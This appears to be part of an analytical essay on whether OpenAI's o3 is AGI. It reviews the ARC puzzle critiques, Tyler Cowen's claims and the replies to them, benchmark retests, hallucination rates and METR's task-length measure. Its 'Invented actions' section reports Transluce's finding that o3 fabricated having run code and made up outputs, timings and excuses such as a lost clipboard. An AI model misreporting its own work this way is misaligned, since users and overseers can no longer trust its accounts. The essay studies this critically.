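### Could mass trial and error explain the score?

Pfister and Jud, of the Lab42 research institute in Davos, made the most developed case against reading the score as a sign of intelligence. They define an agent as more intelligent the more efficiently it can achieve diverse goals in diverse worlds with little knowledge. The argument in Pfister and Jud then runs as follows:

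1. Every ARC rule combines operations from a small, known set, such as reflecting a shape or changing its colour. A solver never has to work out how to frame the problem, which is often the hardest part of solving one.
2. The example pairs include the correct outputs, so a solver can check a candidate rule before submitting an answer.
3. Enough computing power will therefore solve the puzzles by massive trial of combinations, and this is how o3 got its score.
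4. Most problems in the physical world and in human life have neither feature.

They conclude that o3's method cannot be a basis for AGI.

The claim about a small set of operations is roughly true, and a programmer has written out such a set as code. But Pfister and Jud themselves mention that Chollet's list of basic ideas leaves out the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, although several puzzles use them. They also find it unclear whether derived ideas like multiplication or prime numbers count. So the set is less settled than the argument requires. More importantly, even a small set of operations can be combined in a huge number of ways. A hundred operations can form ten billion sequences of five. If each of o3's 1,024 attempts tried fifty rules, which is generous, it would test about 51,000 candidates, or one for every 200,000 sequences, so it would have to be very good at guessing which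 ones to try.

Mitchell came to a similar view. She first wrote that "brute-force compute" defeated the purpose of the test, but then replaced the term with "heuristic search", in which a trained network selects promising candidates. o3 had also reached 75.7% with only six attempts per puzzle, so most of the score didn't depend on the large run.

The evidence that o3 worked by massive trial is also weak. Pfister and Jud take it from Chollet's announcement, including the sentence about the enormous number of paths, but omit his warning that he was speculating. They treat his guess as an established fact about the model, although OpenAI's staff contradicted it.

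Their claim that narrow methods can do well on ARC is much better supported. The best example came after their paper. Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that repeatedly revises its own answer and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Another program, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and no training before it is given a puzzle. It starts each puzzle from random settings, works on that puzzle alone for about twenty minutes, and solves 20% of the evaluation set. Nobody thinks either program is generally intelligent. Since a tiny network that can do nothing else can score 45%, a high ARC score alone can't establish generality, and the case for o3 has to depend on the same model also being good at mathematics, science and programming.

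Trial and error has real limits outside the grids. Pfister and Jud give the example of a coffee machine, where pressing the wrong buttons spoils the drink. A driver who experiments may cause a serious accident. A robot can rehearse in a simulation, but only if its makers already know what the simulation should contain. Pfister and Jud don't count problems, so they haven't shown that this limit applies to "most" of them. They accept that unrestricted trial works for some mathematics, and many programming tasks also come with checks.

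Pfister and Jud propose a replacement test in which an AI must pursue goals in, say, ten worlds it knows nothing about. It might have to build housing for astronauts by controlling a robot on a simulated Mars, or produce a chemical element while inhabiting an alien body on a gas planet with four spatial dimensions. They deliberately drop the comparison with people, who would presumably do badly on the gas planet. Their standard is therefore broader than the usual definitions of AGI, which require only full human ability.

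The paper gives good reason to doubt that o3's score of 87.5% on ARC proves general intelligence. Its subtitle, *OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI*, is a stronger claim that requires evidence of things o3 can't do. The paper includes no tests of o3.

### Did the models find the intended rule?

Mitchell asked whether o3 had solved the puzzles with the kind of abstraction they were meant to measure. She gave the example of a network that DeepMind had trained to play the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks. The network scored very highly, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned which action went with which arrangement of pixels, rather than the concept of a paddle. A solver that understood a puzzle should also be able to solve variations on it.

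Her group later tested this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in the same format. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) had introduced it to compare people with GPT-4 and two earlier prize-winning programs. ConceptARC has 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", and its designers meant them to be easy for people. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave the puzzles to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one attempt and had to produce the output grid and state the rule in plain English. The researchers varied whether the puzzles appeared as digits or images and whether the model could write and run Python code.

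At medium reasoning effort, the percentages of correct grids were:

| Solver | Digits | Digits, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

When the grids were given as digits, o3 scored slightly higher than people had with images. Three models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o, scored much lower, which supports Chollet's view that reasoning models had gained something new. When the models were given images, as people are, their scores dropped sharply, and they often misjudged even the size of the grid.

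The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. They counted a rule as intended if it captured the idea behind the puzzle, as unintended if it fitted the examples some other way, and as incorrect if it didn't fit the examples. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. A human participant and Claude both gave this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by their number of cells, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. o3's rule was to delete all the smallest objects, which didn't fit the examples.

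Gemini's rule is a counterexample to Pfister and Jud's claim that a rule is correct exactly when it reproduces all the example outputs. Several rules can reproduce those outputs and still give different outputs for the test grid. Unintended rules can also give the right answer by luck. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude looked for the values that appeared least often and returned the second smallest of them, which happened to be right.

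Beger and colleagues found that even the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. Accuracy overstated the models' ability at humanlike abstraction when the grids were given as digits, but understated it when they were given as images, because a substantial share of the models' rules for images captured the right idea even though the models couldn't produce the right grid.

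The comparison with people isn't entirely fair. People saw colours, but the researchers turned the colours into digits for the models. Some of the models' shortcuts, such as sorting colours by number, were possible only because of this. The human rules also came only from puzzles that the participants had solved. A model's stated rule may not show how it reached its answer, but the rule and the grid agreed in over 90% of the cases that the researchers checked.

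Beger and colleagues tested o3 at low and medium effort with a single attempt, not the o3-preview model from December 2024, so we can't tell from their results how many of o3-preview's correct grids came from shortcuts. The results do show that reasoning models can score at a human level on such puzzles while often missing the abstraction the puzzles are meant to test. A correct grid is therefore weaker evidence of humanlike abstraction than it seemed in December 2024.

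### What ARC Prize concluded a year later

By January 2026 Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize had a more qualified view of reasoning models. They still considered trained chains of thought as important an invention as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and credited the new systems with "non-zero fluid intelligence". But they now held that a model's reasoning ability depends on its knowledge of the subject. In their view, a model can adapt to tasks somewhat different from those it was trained on if its training covered the broader field well, but reliable work also requires results that can be checked. Their examples from 2025 were a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score in a major university programming contest.

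This is close to Pfister and Jud's complaint about problems that offer no check, although ARC Prize reached it by observing the models. It also qualifies Chollet's explanation in December 2024 that language models already had more than enough knowledge and lacked only the ability to recombine it. A year later, gaps in knowledge were again part of the problem. Chollet and colleagues say that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way, but they don't measure the difference, and people also reason badly about unfamiliar subjects. They judged that AGI had not arrived by Chollet's criterion, and they were preparing a third version of the test to expose more of what was missing.

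Chollet and colleagues had also found a new form of contamination. ARC Prize sends a model its puzzles as bare digits, with no mention of ARC or of colours. Yet while Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was solving one, its reasoning mentioned "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC assigns to those digits. The model must have been trained on a good deal of ARC material and recognised the format. They could not tell whether Google had intended this, or how many points it had added to the model's score.

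A private test set guards against memorised puzzles, but a model may still have seen so many similar puzzles that the private ones are not very new to it. Comparing public and private scores, a check o3-preview passed in 2024, doesn't detect this either, because familiarity with the format and the usual kinds of rule would raise both scores. The Gemini finding is about a different model a year later and proves nothing about o3-preview. But o3-preview had trained on 300 of the public puzzles, so the small gap between its scores can't show how unfamiliar the private ones were.

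## Tyler Cowen's declaration that o3 was AGI in April 2025

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and the economist Tyler Cowen declared it AGI the same day. Cowen is a professor at George Mason University and co-founded the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution. He based his claim largely on having put his own questions to the model, which commentators in December 2024 could not do.

### The two posts

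The first post, *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* on Marginal Revolution, is fewer than 150 words long. "I think it is AGI, seriously," Cowen wrote. He told readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then ask themselves "just how much smarter was I expecting AGI to be?" He dismissed test scores with "Benchmarks, benchmarks, blah blah blah". He suggested that AGI might be like pornography, in that "I know it when I see it", and added that he had now seen it. Justice Potter Stewart used that phrase in a 1964 US Supreme Court case instead of defining hard-core pornography.

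Cowen thought that AGI, however defined, was "not much of a social event per se", because people would take a long time to learn to use it properly. He also did not expect share and bond prices to move much, since investors already knew that AI was progressing fast.

The next day, in Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI*, Cowen wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans, pretty much across the board". He gave three sample questions: why the prose of the Chilean novelist Roberto Bolaño is so electrifying; why early works by David Burliuk, a Futurist painter born in what is now Ukraine, sell for more than late ones; and how Donald Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. Cowen thought o3 answered these better than human experts do, and mentioned that he had talked to "the guy at the center of the Burliuk market".

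In the second post, Cowen also conceded that o3 makes mistakes and that people can trick it, typically with questions that humans find quite simple. He didn't mind if readers preferred not to call it AGI, as long as they admitted how badly it beat people on a vast array of topics. That is a useful retreat from the first post, because anyone can test whether o3 beats people without first agreeing on what AGI means.

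### The argument and its evidence

Cowen did not set out his argument in steps. Pieced together from the two posts, it seems to go like this:

1. A system is AGI if it is about as smart as we expected AGI to be.
2. We expected AGI to answer hard questions on almost any subject at least as well as human experts do.
3. o3 does this, as anyone can find out by asking it many questions.
4. Its failures on simple trick questions don't outweigh this.
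5. So o3 is AGI.

The evidence for step 3 is Cowen's own judgment of o3's answers to questions he chose. He was a better judge than most people, because he reads very widely and had an expert to compare o3 with on Burliuk. But he knew which answers came from o3, and he didn't say how many of them disappointed him. A chat with a dealer also can't be compared closely with a written answer from a model that can search the web.

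Cowen reported no blind comparison of o3 with human experts, though one would have been fairly cheap and o3 might well have won. Someone could have asked a Bolaño scholar, an art dealer and a regional economist to write answers within an hour, with internet access, then mixed these with o3's and had other specialists rank them without knowing who wrote each one.

Some of his questions also have answers that are easier to check than others. Auction records can help check the Burliuk answer, and later economic data the Knoxville one, but judging the Bolaño answer is largely a matter of taste. Even an expert can miss a made-up detail that reads well. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*, recalls that Cowen once posted and later deleted a Francis Bacon quotation that ChatGPT had made up.

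A bigger problem is that all three questions call for a short explanatory essay. None requires the model to complete a job over several weeks or to master something new. Three superb essays would be good evidence that o3 writes superb essays on many subjects, but "pretty much across the board" covers much more than essay writing.

Cowen and Chollet disagree about step 4. By Chollet's criterion, one task that is easy for people and hard for o3 is enough to show that o3 is not AGI. Cowen conceded in passing that such tasks existed, but didn't think they mattered.

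The appeal to expectations in the first two steps helps guard against people who raise their standard each time a model meets it. If someone had written down in 2015 what an AGI would be able to do, it would be fair to hold them to it in 2025. But Cowen didn't quote any such prediction, from himself or anyone else. Readers who had expected AGI to run a company or learn a trade could follow his instructions exactly, ask o3 a hundred questions, and remain unconvinced.

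### What Cowen said before and afterwards

Cowen had already applied a similar standard to a much weaker model. In Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus and AGI* (March 2024), he argued that intelligence is never general and that the concept of AGI was doing more harm than good. He also argued that people who feared AGI would bring doom would be reluctant to admit it had arrived, because there was no sign of doom, as would sceptics like Marcus, because they had spent years disparaging the models.

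He then proposed a "historical" definition, based on whether people five years earlier would have thought Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, was AGI. His answer was yes, and Siegler's *AGI Is Here and Will Never Be* quotes him as saying, "In that sense we have AGI right now."

By that definition, AGI day came at least thirteen months before 16 April 2025, with Claude 3 Opus, which was not a reasoning model. The two posts would be consistent if Claude 3 Opus met the expectations of people in 2019 and o3 was the first model to meet Cowen's own, but he didn't explain it that way.

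In a July 2025 interview, Cowen said that AGI had arrived under the "original definition", according to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025). This definition required a system to match human experts on intellectual tasks and to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He used o3 daily and rated it above a specialist human guide for research and trip planning.

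This was a definition, which the April posts had lacked, but there is little reason to consider it the original one. Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950, decades before anyone wrote of AGI, and matching experts is much harder than passing for a person in conversation. If the definition covers every intellectual task, the simple questions that o3 got wrong are again evidence against the claim that it was AGI.

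When GPT-5 came out the following month, Cowen had early access and used the same method. In Marginal Revolution's *GPT-5, a short and enthusiastic review* (2025), he judged it much better than o3 on the topics that interested him that day, including different kinds of Buddhism and the Irish coinage disputes of 1724. He also found it very accurate on the cuisine of northern Ghana. He did not mention AGI, as one might expect given his belief that it had arrived in April and that the label mattered little.

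His view of the consequences has stayed much the same. In a 2026 podcast interview, Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, Cowen said that the bottleneck was now human adoption rather than the quality of AI. He expected AI to raise annual growth by about half a percentage point, for example from 2% to 2.5% in the United States. (TBPN Digest reports half a point per quarter, which is probably a slip.) He estimated that at least 40% of the American economy is sluggish and massively inefficient, including government, much of higher education and the worst parts of health care. In some of these areas, start-ups would have to displace the existing institutions, which can take a generation. He compared AI to electricity, which took about forty years to spread, but he thought AI would spread faster.

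This is how Cowen could announce AGI and still forecast a quiet day on the stock market. But it also means that slow growth can't show whether he was right, because the economy would change slowly whether AGI existed and people were bad at using it or the models still lacked abilities that most jobs require.

### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, was as impressed as Cowen but made a weaker claim in *On Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2025), published a few days after o3's release.

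Mollick's main demonstration expanded on a task he had given GPT-4 a little over a year earlier, when he asked it for marketing slogans for a new cheese shop. This time he gave o3 a single prompt that asked for twenty slogans for a mail-order cheese shop, criteria for picking the best, a financial and marketing plan that took account of competitors, a logo, and a mock-up of a website selling five to ten cheeses. o3 searched the web, wrote code, and finished everything in under two minutes. The instructions were vague, so it had to fill in many details itself.

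The demonstration is better evidence of o3's range and independence than of the quality of its work. Mollick did not compare the financial plan with an experienced shopkeeper's, and nobody used the materials to try to sell cheese. Still, a person would have needed several different skills to produce them all, and Cowen's essay questions hadn't tested whether o3 could combine those skills.

Mollick then described o3 failing on an altered version of a well-known riddle. In the original, a father and son are in a car crash and the father dies. The surgeon looks at the son and says "I can't operate, that boy is my son", and the answer is that the surgeon is his mother. In the altered version, based on an idea that Colin Fraser first explored and Riley Goodside expanded, a boy who has been in a car accident arrives at the emergency room, and the surgeon says "I can operate on this boy!" The riddle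 then asks how this is possible. Surgeons routinely operate on boys, so nothing needs explaining, but o3 insisted that the surgeon was the boy's mother. Mollick's explanation was that the original appeared so often in o3's training data that the model failed to adapt to the new version.

Some readers of Mollick's newsletter, One Useful Thing, thought this was unfair to o3. Several had made the same mistake because they read "can" as a typo. One noted that o3 had revised its answer on a second attempt, and thought even the error was almost human. A useful assistant has to look past people's typos, which is a good reason not to conclude much from one riddle. But the altered version also leaves out the dead father, so "can" was not the only clue. Another reader thought the best response would have been to ask Mollick which version he meant.

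Mollick concluded that he didn't know whether o3 was AGI, given the problems with defining the term. But he thought people could credibly call o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 "jagged AGI", meaning that they are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but unreliable enough that it often takes human expertise to tell where to trust them. He acknowledged that a calculator could be described the same way, but replied that the new models handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some they weren't specifically trained for.

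One reader objected that o3 plainly fell short of the definition in OpenAI's charter. Mollick replied that the charter sets a very high bar compared with other definitions, and that o3 would have a serious impact over time whatever people called it. Another reader asked whether this would make the locomotive AGI. It would if impact were the only test, so "jagged AGI" has to depend on the breadth of what the models can do. Mollick did not say how many gaps a system can have and still count as AGI.

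He agreed with Cowen that organisations change more slowly than technology, but was less sure that this would hold for AI. If agents like o3 could navigate human systems on their own, nobody would have to redesign those systems for them, and adoption might go much faster. By March 2026 he was suggesting on X that everyone retroactively agree with Cowen that o3 was AGI, according to Blockchain.News' *AGI Debate Rekindled* (2026). This would end the arguments and make it clear that AGI doesn't guarantee a transformation, though people would then need a new word for the more capable system many had meant by AGI. (The Blockchain.News article's commentary mistakes o3 for GPT-3.)

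### Marcus, Voss and other critics

Marcus replied to Cowen the day after the first post. The two had been quarrelling for some time, and Marcus spends much of the reply on Cowen's character, calling him a bully and an industry shill. Two of his objections address Cowen's argument, both concerning his standard for AGI.

One of Marcus's objections was that Cowen had not engaged with any existing definition of AGI. Marcus pointed to his own definition and to those of Legg, Goertzel and Peter Voss, whom he credits with coining the term. He would have accepted an argument against the older standard, which requires an AGI to do any cognitive task a human can, but Cowen had not addressed it. This is fair criticism of the April posts. Cowen had an argument from the year before, that no intelligence is truly general, but it counts as much against calling o3 AGI as against the older standard.

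Marcus also objected that Cowen never explained why o3 had met his bar when earlier models evidently had not. The objection is stronger than Marcus made it, because Cowen had already written that an earlier model met one bar. Unless Cowen explains what changed in April 2025, there is no reason to pick that month over March 2024, or over August 2025, when he found GPT-5 to be another large improvement.

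Voss also disagreed with Cowen, and Marcus included his response. Voss helped coin the term "AGI", which gives him some authority on what it was supposed to mean but no special knowledge of what o3 could do.

Marcus disputed the facts about o3 as well, citing testers who had caught it getting sums wrong and making things up. He thought language models were inherently uneven, doing well when a prompt closely resembles their training data and often failing when it differs subtly. The surgeon riddle is an example of such a failure. The theory less easily explains o3-preview's high score on unpublished ARC puzzles, unless those puzzles resembled its training material more than outsiders could tell. Marcus also said Mollick had acknowledged that o3 was "not really AGI", or at best jagged AGI, but Mollick was more sympathetic to Cowen in his essay than that suggests.

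Another factual reply, the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, compared that score with an average of 60% for ordinary people. For anyone who shares Chollet's definition of AGI, the gap is close to decisive evidence against Cowen's claim. Cowen had dismissed benchmarks in advance, so the gap gave him no reason to change his mind, and the dispute was now about how to judge AGI rather than about the facts.

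Other replies did not address o3's abilities. In *AGI considered harmful*, Milan argued that the term "AGI" is too poorly specified to be useful for systems with such jagged abilities. Milan also noted that people often agree the term is badly specified and then immediately discuss when AGI will arrive.

In New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), a blogger applied a "fanboy discount" to Cowen's praise of o3 but was still willing to believe that its performance was spectacular. The blogger had long predicted that people would understand how language models work before the models reached AGI. If o3 was AGI, that prediction had failed, because nobody yet understood the models. But the blogger cared more about how they work than about what to call them.

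### An agent that downloads a chess engine

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* that it "isn't crazy" to think, as Cowen did, that o3 is AGI, "but this says more about AGI than o3".

They explained what was new about o3, a question Marcus said Cowen had skipped. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to search the web and use other tools while reasoning. The model writes a keyword such as "use-search", and the software around it runs the search and returns the results. Earlier models could do this when prompted, but their developers had at best taught them the format, whereas o3 had learned to use tools well. For example, it could shop for a product the way a person does, reading a few reviews to find out which features matter and then widening or narrowing the choice.

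Narayanan and Kapoor then imagine a future agent with the same design but much more skill at using it. It can find any page online and can download and run code. Suppose someone asks it to play chess. Language models are mediocre players at best, so the agent downloads a chess engine, a program built to calculate moves. On each turn it gives the engine the position and plays the move it returns. The best engines easily beat the best human players, so the agent does too.

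If AGI means outperforming people at a wide variety of tasks, chess now counts as one of those tasks for the agent, and the agent can add others in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think it would arguably be AGI on some definitions, but that it would fail badly at many real-world tasks and couldn't learn new skills from experience unless its developers updated it.

This agent wins its chess games, but the language model inside it plays no better than before, and the world has gained very little because anyone could already download the engine. Whether the agent is good at chess therefore depends on which of these one is asking about. Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three similar families, based on a system's behaviour in controlled settings, its internals and its impact on the world, and they find a serious flaw in each.

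OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its impact, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor care about most. But they object that whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work depends on the world as much as on the system. An AI can't do all of a medical researcher's job unless people let it run large experiments on patients, and they shouldn't, however capable it becomes. No laboratory test can recreate all the complications of real workplaces, so we would find out whether a system met the definition only after years of putting it to work. That seems right for a final verdict, but we can still learn something from a short test, as employers do from giving a job candidate a week's trial.

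Under a definition based on internals, a system counts as AGI if it plans, acquires skills and really understands causes as people do. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers fall back on tests of behaviour like Turing's, and then somebody builds a system that passes the test without the humanlike internals. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change the world well before it is humanlike in every respect, which makes this kind of definition less useful to them.

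Most definitions of AGI are based on behaviour, and in practice they rely on benchmark scores. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines parity between humans and machines by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Developers can build systems that do well on such a test but are of little use for anything else. Cowen also distrusted benchmarks, but he too judged o3 by its behaviour, without using a fixed test.

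The builders of the first nuclear weapons knew for certain that they had succeeded, and the effects were immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither will be true of AGI. Cowen agreed that the effects would be slow, but thought he could tell when AGI had arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the o3 launch had shown the opposite, because some people saw a leap that deserved the name AGI while others saw marginal improvements at best. This disagreement doesn't prove that Cowen was wrong, since one side may have been mistaken, but it does mean that his own judgment could not settle the question for anyone else.

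They guessed that people disagreed because they had different kinds of work in mind. o3 could handle tasks that involved producing something, provided that mistakes did little harm. It was not ready to act on its own in the world. At the time, no company had released a useful agent even for booking travel, which most people find trivial, though a wrong date on a plane ticket can cost the traveller the fare. Cowen's sample questions were all ones where mistakes did little harm, such as a wrong sentence about Bolaño.

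## What tests of the released o3 found

The o3 that Cowen questioned in April 2025 was a different model from the one that scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. Several groups published test results for the April version within a week of its release. None of them set out to test whether it was AGI, but their results bear on that claim.

### Two models called o3

ARC Prize published its retest on 22 April and listed five differences from o3-preview:

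- The released o3 is a different model.
- It can take in images, while o3-preview handled only text.
- It does not have as much test-time compute available as o3-preview had.
- OpenAI did not train it directly on ARC-AGI, though ARC Prize thought it had probably come across some of the public puzzles anyway.
- OpenAI tuned it for chat and other products, which gave it different strengths and weaknesses.

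Users of the released model could choose low, medium or high reasoning effort. ARC Prize tried all three on the semi-private puzzles, but only two produced usable scores:

| Reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41% | 1.9% | $1.22 |
| Medium | 53% | 2.9% | $2.52 |

On ARC-AGI-1, o3 at its medium setting scored more than 20 points below o3-preview's cheaper run. It answered only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong, but getting all seven right would have raised its score only to 60%. Chollet and colleagues still called the performance strong. It was the best ARC Prize had measured for a publicly available model, though only slightly above the roughly 50% that Knoop had listed for o1 pro in December.

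At high effort, o3 usually timed out or failed to respond. It answered 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and got 82% of those right, or about 30 puzzles, fewer than it solved at medium effort. The 82% is not comparable with December's result because the 37 puzzles were not a random sample. Early answers were more often right than later ones, and the puzzles o3 didn't answer tended to be ones that models using less compute had also failed. ARC Prize therefore kept the high-effort runs off its leaderboard and warned against quoting them. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 answered 15 of 120 puzzles at high effort and got about one right.

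The retest shows that the December result, though not disproved, came from a system nobody could buy. Anyone who called the released o3 AGI therefore needed other evidence.

### The second version of the puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, three weeks before the released o3. It keeps the coloured grids and the two attempts. Chollet and colleagues removed the kinds of puzzle that brute-force search could solve, and added ones that test three things existing systems did poorly: treating a shape as a symbol for something else, applying several interacting rules at once, and changing how a rule applies depending on context.

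A made-up puzzle can combine all three. Each grid has some grey shapes and, in one corner, a small key that pairs numbers of holes with colours. The solver must paint each shape the colour the key gives for its number of holes, but remove any shape that touches the border. The rule is easy to understand once stated. It is harder to work out from three examples, because a solver that notices only the recolouring will get every shape on the border wrong.

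The human baseline was also more systematic than the one for ARC-AGI-1. In early 2025, ARC Prize tested candidate puzzles on more than 400 members of the public in San Diego. According to its *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, about nine or ten people tried each puzzle, spending an average of 2.3 minutes on it. ARC Prize kept a puzzle only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. The average human score was 60%, far below the 95% that Chollet had predicted in December for a smart person with no training.

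This procedure favours people somewhat. Puzzles that nine out of ten testers failed were dropped, so those failures probably don't count in the 60%. A perfect score would mean matching what hundreds of people managed between them, so the average is a fairer comparison for a single model. But no plausible correction would close the gap between 60% and 2.9%. On a set of 120 puzzles, 2.9% is three or four puzzles, and the scores at low and medium effort differ by about one puzzle.

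By Chollet's definition, this score is the strongest April evidence that o3 is not AGI. But the designers chose puzzles that people find manageable and existing AI did not, so the score can't show how common such tasks are in ordinary work. Scores on these puzzles also did not stay low for long, as later models did better.

### FrontierMath and its sponsor

o3-preview's score on FrontierMath had been one of the best answers to the complaint that the model was only good at grid puzzles. The score OpenAI announced in December was more than ten times the previous best. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives it as 25.2%. On 18 April, Epoch AI, the research institute that built the test, published its own result of about 10% for the released o3.

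Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had qualified the December figure, saying that OpenAI got over 25% internally "in aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which matched what Epoch found. According to GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025), Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing or a more powerful scaffold (the software that runs the model during a test), and noted that its own test used an updated set of problems. These differences could explain the gap without anyone having invented a number. Still, most people remembered the 25% figure, although the o3 that customers bought performed closer to 10%.

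OpenAI's o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper model released on the same day as o3, had the highest score, nearly twice o3's. This counts against treating hard mathematics as a measure of general ability, since o4-mini also had much less knowledge of the world.

A second problem with the December figure was that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and this became public only on the day it announced o3. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has both the problems and the solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch was still finalising that set when it wrote the explanation. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Epoch needed permission to disclose the sponsorship. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known who was paying, and Epoch accepted that it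 should have been more open with them.

Epoch did not accuse OpenAI of training on the solutions. But readers have to trust a company a great deal when it announces a record on a test it owns, and the holdout set is a sensible remedy. The released o3's score of 10% was still about five times the 2% record from before the December announcement. In Epoch's results, however, it came slightly behind o3-mini at high effort, an earlier and smaller model, so it was not a clear advance on previous models. FrontierMath therefore offered much less support for the claim that o3 was artificial general intelligence than people had thought in December.

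### Invented facts

OpenAI (2025) released o3 with a system card, a document on the model's safety testing. The card includes two tests designed to provoke hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. SimpleQA has about 4,000 questions with short factual answers, and PersonQA has questions about people based on publicly available facts.

| Test | Model | Correct | Hallucinated |
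|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% |
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% |

OpenAI says that o3 gets more right and more wrong because it makes more claims overall, and that the cause needs more research. The figures fit that explanation. In three of the four rows, the correct and false percentages add up to less than 100%, presumably because the model sometimes declined to answer. If so, o1 declined 37 of every hundred PersonQA questions and o3 declined 8. For every hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more false ones. When o1 answered, it was right about 75% of the time, compared with 64% for o3.

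Willison (2025) doubted that o3's doubled hallucination rate on PersonQA deserved the dozens of headlines it got, since OpenAI had shared no further details of the test. The test also doesn't reflect well how people use o3 in ChatGPT, where the model can search the web.

OpenAI's later *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers answers to real users, is a better guide. In it, 12.7% of o3's factual claims were incorrect, and 22% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. The older GPT-4o did about equally well, at 12.9% and 20.6%. Reasoning training had made o3 far better at mathematics, but apparently had not made its ordinary answers more accurate. GPT-5 with reasoning cut the share of responses with a major error to 4.8%, so this was not a permanent limit of reasoning models.

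### Invented actions

Transluce, a research lab that investigates AI systems, tested a pre-release version of o3 that had no tool for running code. The lab generated over a thousand conversations, some with human prompters and some with AI agents built to probe the model, and used its own software to search them for odd behaviour. In 71 conversations, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop "outside of ChatGPT" and to have copied the numbers into its answer. Transluce also counted 352 instances in which o3 made up detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run.

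Mowshowitz reproduces one of the exchanges in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*. A user asked for a random prime number, and o3 gave one, citing "overwhelming statistical evidence" that it was prime. When the user pressed further, o3 produced the output, complete with timings, of a test it said it had run. The number was divisible by 3. o3 then said that it had made a typing error, that a clipboard glitch had lost the real prime, and that it couldn't recover the number because it had already closed the program.

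Transluce speculated that rewarding only correct final answers in training may encourage blind guessing, and that pretending to run code may even help a model on some training problems. This would explain why OpenAI's reasoning models made such claims more often than its GPT models did. Outsiders can't see how OpenAI trained the models, so this remains a guess.

The 71 conversations are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter these fabrications, because Transluce was partly looking for failures and the o3 in ChatGPT can actually run code. People also lie about having done work. But the finding matters for anyone who judges a model by talking to it. o3 sometimes made up its account of how it reached an answer, and the false account was fluent and became more detailed under questioning, which an interviewer would normally take as a sign of real knowledge.

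### An hour and a half of work

METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, measured how long a task o3 could complete on its own. It gives a model many tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and rates each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which for o3 was about an hour and a half. METR found that o3 was more capable than other public models and exceeded METR's projections from the earlier trend.

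Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, this is probably the most relevant number of the spring, because it comes closest to measuring unsupervised work. It showed impressive progress, but o3 was still far from able to do a job. A working day is about five stretches of an hour and a half. If o3 had an even chance of succeeding at each, and a single failure ruined the day's work, it would complete about one day in thirty. This estimate is crude, since an agent can sometimes notice a failure and repair it. A system that needed that much checking would not be "highly autonomous", as the charter requires.

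METR's figure may be too low. The testers had only a few weeks, used simple scaffolds and made no special effort to draw out the model's best performance. Three weeks of engineering had more than doubled o1's result on an early version of the same measure.

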